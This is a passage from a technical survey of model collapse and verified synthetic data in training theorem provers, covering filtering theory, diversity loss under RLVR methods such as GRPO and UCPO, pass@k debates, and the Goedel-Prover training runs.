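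The model also leaves out the loss of variety that filtering can cause. It keeps the spread of the generated values fixed, with a variance of 1 in the example above, but the values that pass the filter from −1 to 1 have a variance of about 0.29. If each generation learned its spread from the accepted values, as real generative models do, the variance would fall in every round. The paper acknowledges that its regression setting combines quality and variety into a single distance from the true coefficients.

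### Two tests with real models

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports an experiment that started with a small generator trained on 500 real images of handwritten digits. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, filtered the generator's output. For each digit from 0 to 9, it kept the 10% of generated images it rated most realistic, and the generator then trained on those.

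After 40 rounds of retraining with a filter trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's FID was 21.17. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. A generator trained directly on those real images scored 17.56. Retraining without a filter badly damaged the quality and variety of the images.

Much of the gain came from information that the filter passed to the generator, since the filter had learned from 120 times as many real images. When the filter was trained on fewer real images, performance plateaued early or even declined. When the generator also started from all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented the severe degradation but no longer improved the FID.

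A different measure, based on the probability the model assigns to real test images, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, even as the generated digits kept getting sharper. The paper attributes the plateau in quality partly to the small initial dataset and partly to the filter, which disproportionately rejected kinds of image that were harder to generate. Filtering each digit separately kept easy digits from crowding out the others, but nothing protected unusual ways of writing the same digit.

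The language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarized real news articles, and the team retrained it on the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. Its score rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without a filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value, so the experiment shows that filtering can improve a model but provides little evidence about whether it prevents degradation.

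### Filtering also selects the questions

In the regression model of *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, the loop collects the same number of accepted examples for each of a fixed set of inputs, so difficult inputs cannot drop out of the data. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, remove this restriction by drawing inputs at random from the distribution that the model will face later. Their filter accepts an answer if it lies within a tolerance δ of the true value.

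The first model has d coefficients estimated from n real examples, so its typical error is about √(d/n). Sheen and Zhou add random noise of size σ to its predictions to produce varied answers, much as developers raise a language model's sampling temperature.

If the noise (σ) is large compared with the tolerance (δ), the filter tends to accept answers in which the noise happened to cancel the model's error, so training on them corrects the model. When every coefficient is updated, the squared error inherited from the first model is multiplied by roughly (δ/σ)⁴. Halving the tolerance therefore cuts this part of the error to about one-sixteenth.

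If the noise is smaller than the tolerance, and the tolerance is smaller than the model's typical error, the filter mostly accepts answers to questions on which the model was already accurate. The model then learns almost nothing from the accepted answers, even though they are all close to the truth, and the inherited error stays on the order of d/n however many examples pass.

Over repeated rounds, the size of the verifier's tolerance δ relative to the noise σ affects how quickly inherited error shrinks. With a tight enough tolerance and enough accepted examples, each round multiplies the inherited squared error by at most (2/9)(δ/σ)⁴, and the small sampling error that remains does not build up. With a tolerance much larger than the noise, cutting the inherited error by a fixed proportion takes at least on the order of (δ/σ)² rounds.

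Stricter checking can also increase error. When training updates only some coefficients and freezes the rest, the error can first fall and then rise as the tolerance tightens. The frozen coefficients still contain errors, and fewer accepted examples remain to average out their effect. Sheen and Zhou also trained a linear model to predict human ratings of how similar two sentences are. An intermediate tolerance worked best even when training updated every coefficient, though noise in the ratings may have contributed.

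A proof checker's strictness is fixed, but a prover's attempts can be more or less varied. If the attempts are nearly identical, the proofs that pass mostly repeat what the prover can already do. The prover learns more when an unusual attempt proves a theorem that its usual approach cannot.

Selection by difficulty also occurs in theorem proving. Suppose a prover succeeds on 80% of its attempts at 500 easy theorems and 2% of its attempts at 500 hard ones. One attempt at each theorem yields about 400 easy proofs and 10 hard ones, so hard theorems fall from half of the original set to 2.4% of the training data. With 16 attempts per theorem and one proof kept for each, as in *Goedel-Prover*, the expected yield is about 500 easy proofs and 138 hard ones. The hard share is then 22%, up from 2.4% but still less than half of its original level.

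### Questions that no attempt answers

Extra attempts don't help with a theorem that the prover has no chance of proving. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding an outside source of answers, such as a person. Its loop has a fixed list of questions and a perfect check. In each round, the model makes k attempts at every question, and the loop keeps a correct answer if there is one. It sends the remaining questions to the outside source, which must answer at least a share β of them correctly. All the outside answers, including the wrong ones, enter the training data with a small total weight.

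Amin and colleagues prove that the model eventually answers almost every question on the list correctly. Suppose the list has 10,000 questions and the outside source gets only 10% right. If its answers are given a suitably small weight, 74 rounds with 179 attempts per question are enough to reach 99% accuracy with a probability of about 98.6%. The wrong outside answers do little lasting harm because verified correct answers accumulate over the rounds and outweigh them.

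Even with a perfect verifier, the guarantee fails if the outside source contributes nothing. If no attempt at a question ever succeeds, the loop has no correct answer to learn from. This limit comes partly from the set-up, which assumes that the model reproduces the answers in its training data but not that learning one answer helps it with other questions. Real provers do generalize, so training on proofs of easier theorems may help them prove harder ones.

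The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the outside source can correctly answer a share β of whatever questions remain, even when only the hardest are left. Taken literally, this means that when one question remains, the source must answer it correctly. If that question is to prove a theorem that nobody has proved, such a source may not exist.

### When the questions are synthetic too

For theorem proving, the most important assumption in these results is that the questions come from outside the loop. Feng and colleagues take them from the true distribution, and only the answers are synthetic. Amin and colleagues use a fixed list of questions. Sheen and Zhou draw fresh questions, but from the same distribution they use for testing. The language experiments also used real news articles.

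An outside supply of questions can improve a model even without an outside check. Llama-2 improved after training on the summaries it rated most probable, whereas the transformer in the eigenvalue task gained nothing from choosing among its own answers. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to new information in the articles Llama-2 summarized, since it selected from a larger pool of them than it had originally trained on. If an experiment adds both a checker and new questions, some of its gains may therefore come from the questions.

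*Goedel-Prover* comes fairly close to the theorems' assumption, because its statements are translations of existing problems. Other systems also write their own theorems, and the results don't establish whether their provers improve at anything beyond what they generate. Suppose a developer wants a prover for algebra and geometry, but the generated theorems are all about algebra. With a perfect checker, ψ is 0 and the breakdown point is 1. The prover may well become excellent at algebra, but the theorem gives no guarantee about geometry, because no geometry questions entered the loop.

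A loop could also reach this state gradually. Finite sampling can eliminate kinds of theorem, as it can proof techniques, and hard theorems are especially at risk because fewer of their proofs enter the training data. The error rate p also becomes less informative when the system writes its own questions. A falling p on outside questions means the model is getting better at them, but here p can also fall because the questions have become easier.

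*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) models the choice of questions by treating the conjecturer, the model that writes new theorems, as a rule for turning one distribution of theorems into another. The framework connects two theorems only if every prover under consideration has nearly the same chance of proving each. One of its main results assumes that the conjecturer moves at random along these connections and that the network of theorems is sufficiently connected. If no path led from the starting theorems to some area of mathematics, such a conjecturer would never reach that area. Even a perfect proof checker could not correct this, because the omission would give it nothing to reject.

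## Correct answers can still become less varied

Premise 3 is that the accepted examples continue to cover what the model should be able to do. A finite sample can miss a rare technique even when every example in it is correct. Reinforcement learning adds to this loss because it makes successful outputs more likely, and most of the increase goes to outputs that were already common.

### A reward that treats all routes alike

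Suppose a prover can prove a theorem by three routes. It takes route A with probability 0.30, route B with probability 0.08 and route C with probability 0.02, and it fails the other 60% of the time. RLVR trains the prover to increase its average reward, which for a pass-or-fail check is the chance of passing, here 0.40. A prover that always took route A would have the highest possible average, 1, and so would one that never failed and used all three routes equally often.

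Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any model that gives only correct answers is a stationary point of the RLVR objective, meaning that the gradient of the average reward is zero there. The average reward is the sum of the probabilities of the correct answers, and for such a model that sum is already 1, its maximum, however the model divides the probability among them.

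So the reward doesn't protect variety, but the theorem doesn't imply that variety will fall. Whether it does depends on how training reaches a high success rate. Lochab and colleagues analyse group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

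All accepted attempts in a group get the same score, so how much a route is reinforced depends on how often it appears. In a group of 100 attempts, route A would be reinforced about 30 times and route C about twice. Route A then appears more often in the next group. Lochab and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio between two correct routes' probabilities changes, on average, in proportion to the difference between those probabilities. A route with a probability far below 1/K, where K is the group size, usually doesn't appear in the group, so it gets no reinforcement and loses probability as the others gain it.

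The table tracks the example in a minimal model with one adjustable score for each route and one for failure. Training applies the exact average GRPO update, so no route is lost by chance during sampling.

| Chance of success | Route A's share of correct answers | Route B's share | Route C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 99% | 96.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

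Route C falls from 2% of all attempts to 0.6%, even though the checker accepts it every time it appears. A real network would behave less simply because its routes share parameters, so training on one can help or hurt another.

If the three routes started out equally likely, training would reinforce them equally on average, but any one group of attempts would contain more of some route by chance. In a simulation by Lochab and colleagues, GRPO amplified these chance differences until one arbitrary route dominated. The narrowing happens while the model still fails sometimes, because once every attempt in a group passes, all the scores are zero and the group has no further effect.

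### The filtered model

A model's output has to change somewhat if the model is to stop failing. A useful baseline is the filtered model, which is the distribution we would get by running the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and discarding every failure. In the example, dividing each route's probability by 0.40, the base model's chance of being correct, gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, the first row of the table.

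Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that of all the models that never fail, the filtered model is the closest to the base model in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The filtered model keeps the ratios between correct routes unchanged, so it loses none of them. Filtering makes route C more common, at 5% of outputs.

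A finite sample from the filtered model can still miss a route. The chance that 16 accepted proofs all miss route C is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. If the next model learned only from those 16 proofs, its training data would contain no errors, but the model might lose route C. With the more concentrated distribution in the last row of the table, the chance of missing route C would be about 91%.

Expert iteration can sample directly from the filtered model. *Goedel-Prover* kept one accepted proof per statement at random, so a theorem like the one in the example would contribute route C 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning does not by itself single out the filtered model, or any other, as best. Developers often add a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence from the base model, and with that penalty there is one best model. It multiplies the base model's probability of every correct output by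 the same factor, e^(1/β), and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. As β shrinks, it approaches the filtered model.

Dymetman argues that real networks can miss this target and end up much more concentrated. Language models write one token at a time, so to match the filtered model, they would have to predict at every token which continuations will eventually pass. For some checks, no network of the usual kind can do this exactly. Repeating one memorized answer is easier. When β is small, a slightly higher success rate outweighs a large loss of variety, so training favours a model that repeats a few answers that reliably pass over a varied one that sometimes fails.

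In a toy example, a model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last are the same. Its choice of third digit depends only on the second, so it cannot reliably copy the first, but it can pass reliably by writing the same digit three times. At 1/β = 5, training gave the sequences 000, 111 and 222 a combined probability of 97%. At 1/β = 10, 000 alone had 97%. The six other passing sequences, which have a combined probability of about 49% under the filtered model, had almost vanished.

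Dymetman calls the general argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Collapse can also have causes other than a limited network. A version of the toy model that could represent the filtered model still collapsed when β was small, because training reached the easy solution first. Starting training from a model trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the problem.

The proposed remedy is to reverse the direction of the KL divergence, so that training penalizes a model for failing to cover the filtered model's outputs. Dymetman, a co-author of Kruszewski et al. (2026), cites experiments from that paper in which objectives closer to this one preserved more variety, though coverage traded off against precision. Training on a random accepted proof, as in expert iteration, approximates the same objective.

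### What happened to Lean proofs

The clearest test with a proof checker comes from *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025). The researchers used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, an openly available prover, on 9,600 theorems, nearly all from the Lean Workbook. They made one pass through the set, sampling 32 proofs per theorem, and then gave the prover up to 512 attempts at each of 200 held-out theorems.

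Training substantially improved the prover's score at 1 to 16 attempts. The advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, and at the largest numbers the prover did worse than it had before training. Lean had checked every rewarded proof, so rewards for wrong proofs cannot explain the decline.

To find out which proofs GRPO had favoured, He and colleagues compared the probabilities of accepted proofs of the first 800 theorems before and after training. Training had usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones. They call this rank bias. They note that the GRPO objective doesn't itself favour likely proofs, and suspect that the bias comes from the optimizer.

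Rare proofs matter most when a prover gets many attempts. If it proves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average, raising that probability by a fifth increases pass@512 from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 stays around 0.2%. For a theorem it proves half the time, the same increase raises pass@1 from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 is already almost 100%.

The team's remedy, the unlikeliness reward, ranks the proofs in each group by probability and gives the more likely ones a smaller reward. The most likely accepted proof receives about 0.75, the least likely receives close to 1, and a failed proof still receives nothing. The team combined this with two optimization steps per batch instead of one. GRPO stops raising a proof's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, so the second step acts mainly on proofs still below that limit. They also increased the KL penalty fivefold. The stronger penalty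 alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but improved little on the original prover.

With all three changes, the prover did better when given many attempts and slightly worse when given one or two. It proved 8,065 of the training theorems in a single pass, compared with 7,860 for standard GRPO and 7,707 for the original prover. The number of unique proofs it wrote fell at first and then recovered, but kept falling under standard GRPO.

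He and colleagues then used the remedy in a larger run on 11,000 theorems and compared the result with DeepSeek's own reinforcement-trained version of the same prover.

| Prover | Held-out theorems, pass@32 | Held-out theorems, pass@128 | miniF2F, pass@32 | miniF2F, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 83.1% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek's version | 84.8% | 87.5% | 49.2% | 51.2% |
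| He and colleagues' version | 84.3% | 88.8% | 48.8% | 50.6% |

The two trained provers differ by about as much as the margins of error, which are mostly between half a point and one point, so neither is clearly better. DeepSeek also used GRPO, and its version beat the original prover on both sets at 128 attempts, so reinforcement learning doesn't always push a prover below its starting point at that budget. Switching to expert iteration doesn't always prevent the decline. He and colleagues cite Dang and colleagues (2025), who found the same decline with expert iteration at large numbers of attempts and reduced it by averaging the trained model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint.

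### Aiming for an even split

The unlikeliness reward favors rare answers but doesn't specify how common each should become. UCPO, a method from Lochab and colleagues, does so by adding a penalty to GRPO that is lowest when the model gives every correct answer equal probability. In practice, the penalty redistributes some of the reinforcement from accepted answers the model often produces to accepted answers it rarely produces.

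Lochab and colleagues argue for an even split because it is more robust. If route A became unusable after training, the filtered model would succeed 25% of the time, while a model that split its attempts equally would succeed 67% of the time. They prove that an even split gives the best worst-case performance when the developer doesn't know which routes will fail.

The experiments trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on competition problems with checkable answers. Averaged over five benchmarks, pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher with UCPO than with GRPO. The largest gain was 13 points on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, so the model solved four more. Average pass@1 fell by two points for the smallest model and hardly changed for the others. The correct solutions also shared fewer equations with UCPO than with GRPO.

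Both remedies treat an answer as rare if the model gives that exact text a low probability. A familiar proof with an odd variable name or an unnecessary step also has a low probability, so a prover could earn the bonus without learning a new idea. Probability can't be split evenly over all valid proofs, because adding harmless steps to one proof produces infinitely many others. The theory in UCPO avoids this problem by treating each strategy as a single answer, but the training method uses the probabilities of individual texts.

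### Counting distinct solutions

Measuring variety properly requires a rule for when two correct answers count as different. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces MODEBENCH, a benchmark whose checker applies such a rule. For every answer, the checker reports whether it is correct and which "mode", or distinct solution, it belongs to. The benchmark has five kinds of task: graph colouring, reaching a target number by arithmetic, Python programming, algebra and choosing ingredients under constraints. In graph colouring, each valid colouring is a mode. In algebra, answers that reach the same result through different steps can count as different modes.

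d'Aliberti and colleagues measure the chance that two correct answers to the same problem belong to different modes. Counting the distinct correct answers in a batch would be misleading, because a model that fails less often has more opportunities to produce them. If the modes have shares q₁, q₂ and so on of the correct answers, the measure is 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …). For the three proof routes, it is 0.40 in the filtered model and 0.07 in the last row of the earlier table. An even split would give 0.67.

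The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each kind of task with three reinforcement learning methods. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method, most sharply in Python. Before this training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

Much stronger models also showed little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, made eight attempts at each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but they averaged only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Even 512 attempts at the Python problems, which have several hundred possible solutions on average, found only between one and four. The tests didn't include a version of the model from before its reinforcement learning, so they don't show that RLVR caused the lack of variety.

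The team's remedy, replay, stores the first answer a model finds for each new mode of a training problem and keeps training the model on all the stored modes equally. The model therefore practices a solution it has found once as much as one it finds constantly. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, an even smaller model, the best version raised pass@8 by 90% over a standard method and nearly doubled the effective number of modes, averaged over the five kinds of task. Eight alternatives, including UCPO, did less well on average, although some did well on individual tasks.

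Part of the benefit could come from training again on old successes. To separate this from the effect of balance, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared their method, which replays modes equally, with a version that replayed each mode in proportion to how often the model had found it. Equal replay preserved more variety, with about 0.6 more modes per problem in graph colouring, and overall correctness was about the same.

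The gains also held when the problems changed. The team took a set of eight answers, removed an option from the problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked the answers again. Models trained with replay were more likely to have at least one answer that still worked.

None of these tasks used Lean, where replay would be harder to apply. Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a developer would have to write a separate rule for what counts as a different proof. Grouping proofs by the main lemmas they use might work, but it would miss differences in how proofs combine those lemmas. Replay also keeps only solutions the model has already found.

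### What a falling pass@k means

Researchers disagree about whether a decline in pass@k at large k means a model has lost ability. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR raised pass@1 in several model families, but that the trained models solved fewer problems than their base models at large k. They concluded that RLVR does not extend reasoning ability beyond that of the base model.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) proposes a different explanation. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, which suggests a success rate of about 12.5%. At that rate, it would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. Even a true rate of 2% gives a pass@256 of 99.4%. Further training on the problem can therefore barely raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's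 output. By this standard, most RLVR updates are overtraining.

To see this over time, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the same problems. Between the fifth and the last pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved some of these early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that the base model could solve. Chance could account for some of the gains, since a base model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

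A second experiment is more informative because it changed the training itself, and it shows that RLVR need not reduce pass@256. When the team updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes could produce progressively larger declines.

It is weaker evidence of new ability. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, training can only make those failures less likely, which shifts probability to other outputs. Some of it may go to correct solutions that the base model already produced less than once in 256 attempts. No finite number of attempts can distinguish a very rare ability from a missing one, so this part of the dispute may have no clear answer.

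The full method that Yuan and colleagues built on this idea gives most of its weight to problems with few or no successes. The trained model's pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on three of four benchmarks and ten points higher on the fourth, the 30-problem AIME 2025. Pass@1 rose on all four. On one benchmark, ordinary reinforcement learning cut pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%, while the new method kept it at 78.5%. In most cases, then, the method prevented a loss but did not extend the range of problems the model could solve.

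The overtraining account does not explain where the losses occur. Solving a problem more reliably does not lower a model's pass@256 on it, so the losses must occur on other problems. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds them among problems that the base model rarely solves in one attempt but can solve given many. If the success rate is 1%, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 92% of the time, and GRPO then gets no training signal from the problem. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the parameters that all problems share, so the model can lose the rare solution before training rewards it.

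Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times and tested the results on 3,000 rarely solved problems. After GRPO, the model could no longer solve an average of 654 of them. Zhou's remedy first has the base model attempt each problem eight times. If any attempt passes, GRPO trains on the problem as usual. If none does, training only keeps the model close to the base model on that problem. This reduced the average number of problems the model could no longer solve to 91.

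The losses were barely visible in the averages on a standard test set. GRPO raised pass@1 from the base model's 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%. With the remedy, pass@1 was 29.0% and pass@256 was 73.0%.

Yuan and colleagues train mostly on problems with no successes, whereas Zhou trains on problems with at least one success and protects those with none. Both remedies kept pass@256 very close to or above the base model's level. Training on problems that a model can already solve therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, as long as something protects the rare solutions. The experiments used different models and problem sets, so they don't show which remedy is better.

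Whether RLVR also creates new abilities matters little for premise 3, because on both accounts a model can lose solutions it once had even when every rewarded answer passes the check. These experiments checked only final answers, so some of the base models' successes in 256 attempts may have been lucky guesses. Lucky guesses don't pass Lean's check, so the decline He and colleagues reported is stronger evidence of a real loss of coverage.

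### Problems that never reach the checker

The losses described so far involve problems in the training set or ones much like them, but a kind of problem can also be missing from the loop altogether. Liu's paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, distinguishes the validity of a particular proof, which Lean can establish, from how well a prover handles the tasks people care about. Claims about the latter also depend on which tasks were checked.

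Suppose that 10% of the problems a developer cares about are in geometry, and none of them reaches the checker. Two provers with identical checking records could then have true failure rates ten percentage points apart, if one solved every geometry problem and the other solved none. Liu proves the general result that the gap can be as large as the share of problems that never reach the checker. Checking a billion proofs instead of a thousand would not help, because the extra proofs would contain no geometry either.

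Liu also proves an upper limit on the failure rate of a fixed model. The limit counts every task of a kind that the checked data doesn't cover as a failure. For covered tasks, it adds the loss measured on checked examples to allowances for errors in formalization, for differences between how loss is measured on proofs and on tasks, and for the uncertainty of a finite test.

These results concern what we can learn about a model from its checking record. They don't show that recursive training will make a kind of problem disappear, or how quickly it might. Evidence that this can happen has to come from elsewhere, such as the sampling results and the experiments above. Liu's "support-loss form of collapse" and proposed reporting procedure are both definitions. The procedure, which reveals gaps but doesn't fill them, requires a developer to state which population of tasks a claim covers and how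 the checked proofs relate to those tasks, then to test each kind of task before claiming a low failure rate.

A theorem in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) leads to a similar conclusion for developers who each see only part of the world's data and use that part to filter synthetic examples. Apart from a small correction, a model's error on the full distribution is at most its error on the filtered data plus a term that grows with the distance between the two distributions. That term remains in the bound even if the model learns the filtered data perfectly.

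The paper adds that access to "ground truth" could in theory prevent collapse. The result of this theorem depends on how closely the filtered data match the full distribution, and correct verdicts on individual examples don't guarantee a match.

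## Provers trained on their own checked proofs of supplied theorems

Developers have trained theorem provers for many rounds on their own checked proofs, and the results test premises 2 and 3 in practice. In the runs described here, the theorems came mostly from libraries, textbooks and contests, and the provers generated the proofs.

### Eight rounds on a mathematics library

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the earliest runs, which is still among the most informative because it had a control. The run used about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, which also contains human proofs of them. The model suggested one tactic at a time, and a search program explored eight suggestions at each of up to 512 points in a search.

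In each round, the current model searched once for a proof of every theorem. The team then returned to the original model and trained it on the human proofs plus every distinct proof step from the successful searches so far. By the end, models had generated more than 90% of the training data.

The table gives scores on theorems held out of training. One attempt here means one full search.

| Prover | Mathlib, pass@1 | Mathlib, pass@64 | miniF2F, pass@1 | miniF2F, pass@64 |
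|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the loop | 56.3% | 72.0% | 28.5% | 41.2% |
| After eight rounds on mathlib | 62.6% | 75.8% | 31.3% | 44.1% |
| After eight rounds on a wider set | 61.7% | 75.3% | 33.6% | 47.3% |

Scores rose at 64 attempts as well as at one, whereas in He and colleagues' reinforcement learning run, the prover's scores fell at large numbers of attempts. But the gains slowed early. On mathlib, pass@1 grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the curve were exactly logarithmic, the first round would have added about 2 points and the eighth about a third of a point, and another 6.3 points would take more than 70 further rounds.

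To test whether extra searching without any training would have produced the same improvement, Polu and colleagues ran a second loop that kept searching with the starting model and never retrained it. They counted a theorem as solved once any search had proved it. The number of solved theorems grew substantially faster with retraining, even after adjusting for the computing time that retraining used.

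The comparison with the control was most informative on 5,600 inequalities that a program had generated by combining well-known ones, such as Cauchy–Schwarz, to a chosen depth. The team gave the model sample proofs only for shallow inequalities. The retrained models proved six of the 800 deepest, while the control proved none. This small difference suggests that training on easier theorems can help a model prove harder ones.

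The wider set in the table's last row combined mathlib, these inequalities and 327 contest-style problems that the team formalized by hand. The loop eventually solved 100 of the 327. Because the wider set also meant more searches, the team compared it with a mathlib-only loop that ran even more, about 50,000 per round compared with 33,200 for the wider set. The team attributes the wider set's better miniF2F scores to the new theorems. On mathlib, the prover trained on the wider set did slightly worse than the one trained on mathlib alone.

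The loop kept the human proofs, restarted from the same model and removed duplicates, all of which worked against narrowing. Removing duplicates weakens the feedback that makes common proof steps more common, because a step that appears in fifty successful searches enters the training data once, the same as a step that appears in only one. Polu and colleagues found removing duplicates important for keeping the loop stable, but they give no figures for a loop that kept them.

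Over the rounds, the average proof of a mathlib training theorem shrank from 4.8 steps to 4.0, even though the model was proving more theorems. The search favoured goals predicted to have short proofs, which pushed the loop toward shorter ones. Shorter proofs may be better, but the average doesn't measure whether the model could still find the longer ones.

### Translated contest problems

Formalizing problems by hand is slow, so Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's language model Codex to translate 3,908 competition problems into the formal language of Isabelle, another proof checker. The syntax was valid in 3,363 of the translations. The starting prover found proofs for 782 of these, and a prover trained on the new proofs found 1,011.

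The score on the miniF2F test set rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after one round of training and to 35.2% after the second. The test set has 244 problems, so the first round added about ten solved problems and the second added about three. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

This loop also kept its human proofs, removed duplicates and restarted from the same model each time. The translated problems were the new part, and the rise in the score suggests that they helped. But Wu and colleagues changed the problems and the amount of training together, so the run doesn't separate the two effects. The test problems were also similar to the training problems, since miniF2F takes some of its problems from the same collection. Only 38 of 150 sampled translations were perfect, so much of the benefit probably came from proving statements that differed from the originals.

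### How Goedel-Prover's supply of theorems grew

The run that produced Goedel-Prover used nearly 500 times as many translations, and Lin and colleagues added them in stages. The table leaves out the Lean Workbook, which was in the pool throughout.

| Round | Translated statements in the pool | With an accepted proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 | 72,400 | |
| 2 | 270,000 | 128,700 | 56,300 |
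| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 32,500 |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 264,600 |
| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 | 10,700 |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 6,700 |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 444,500 |
| 8 | 1,640,000 | 915,700 | 28,000 |
| 9 | 1,640,000 | 928,200 | 12,500 |

Between rounds 1 and 9, the three rounds that enlarged the pool of statements account for 89% of the new proofs. When the pool stayed the same, the increase in proofs soon dropped to between 1% and 3% a round. This pattern doesn't show by itself that new statements made the prover better, because the previous prover may already have been able to prove many of them.

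In a separate, more direct test, Lin and colleagues trained provers on statement sets of different sizes, with a single model supplying all the proofs. The provers' average score on three benchmarks rose steadily with set size. This isolates the value of having more statements, but the test did not cover repeated rounds.

Another possible cause of the slowdown is that the loop was running out of usable theorems rather than losing its ability to learn. When people later checked a sample of the unsolved statements, they judged more than 80% to be mistranslations. If that held for the whole pool, fewer than 150,000 of the roughly 700,000 unsolved statements were faithful translations of their problems.

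Most of the statements added in round 7 were second translations of problems already in the pool, written by a model with a different style. Such repetition can still help a prover. For one problem about an even function, Goedel-Prover proved one model's translation in 14 of 16 attempts and the other's in none. Training on both styles gave an average score of 44.7%, compared with 43.3% and 43.8% for the two styles separately. Combining the styles also provides more proofs to train on, which may explain part of that small gain.

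### A loss that the main benchmark missed

The clearest sign of lost coverage in this run comes from ProofNet, a benchmark drawn mostly from undergraduate textbooks. Its problems rely on abstract definitions, whereas miniF2F's mostly need longer reasoning about elementary objects. Lin and colleagues trained the sixth prover with and without human proofs from mathlib and compared both versions with the DeepSeek prover that had supplied the loop's first proofs.

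| Prover | miniF2F | ProofNet | Held-out translated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's prover, which started the loop | 50.0% | 16.0% | 53.6% |
| Sixth prover, without mathlib proofs | 56.6% | 13.3% | 59.2% |
| Sixth prover, with mathlib proofs | 54.1% | 15.6% | 58.8% |

Without the human proofs in mathlib, the loop's prover was much better at contest problems (miniF2F) than the prover it had learned from, but worse at textbook mathematics (ProofNet). Adding the human proofs recovered most of the loss on ProofNet but lost some of the gain on miniF2F. This comparison isolates the effect of including human proofs, which improved textbook mathematics at the expense of contest problems and did not raise the overall average.

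ProofNet has only 371 problems, so the drop of 2.7 points is at most about ten problems. DeepSeek had also trained its prover on mathlib, so the drop may reflect what the new training data left out rather than damage that built up over the rounds. Either cause matters for coverage. Lean accepted every proof in the training set, and a developer who watched only miniF2F would have seen steady improvement. Scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated across training rounds and settings.

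On the contest problems in miniF2F, Goedel-Prover kept its lead over DeepSeek's prover at 25,600 attempts per problem, solving 64.7% compared with 58.5%. Training the finished prover further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised its score by 3 points at 32 attempts but by only 0.4 points at 3,200.

The prover also began to overuse Lean's `try` tactic, which lets a proof continue whether or not the tactic inside it works. The average proof contained 1.5 uses of `try` before GRPO and 5.2 afterwards. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of accepted and rejected proofs, the average reached 10.9. Useless `try` commands don't invalidate a proof, so Lean still accepts proofs that contain them.

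Favouring short proofs during DPO cut the average to 1.1, but the score at 3,200 attempts was still only 0.4 points above the original prover's, so the habit was not the whole reason that extra attempts helped so little.

Lin and colleagues also tested a preference for hard problems. They got their best GRPO result, 60.4%, by training on theorems that the prover solved in at most half of its attempts. Training on all solvable theorems gave 59.2%, and training only on those solved in at most a quarter of attempts gave 58.2%. The sets also differed in size, from 30,000 to 200,000 theorems, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference.

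### The second Goedel-Prover

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) tackled the loss of variety. Late in both supervised training and reinforcement learning, they saw pass@1 rise while pass@32 fell. They therefore averaged the trained model's weights with the base model's after each main stage, as Dang and colleagues had done.

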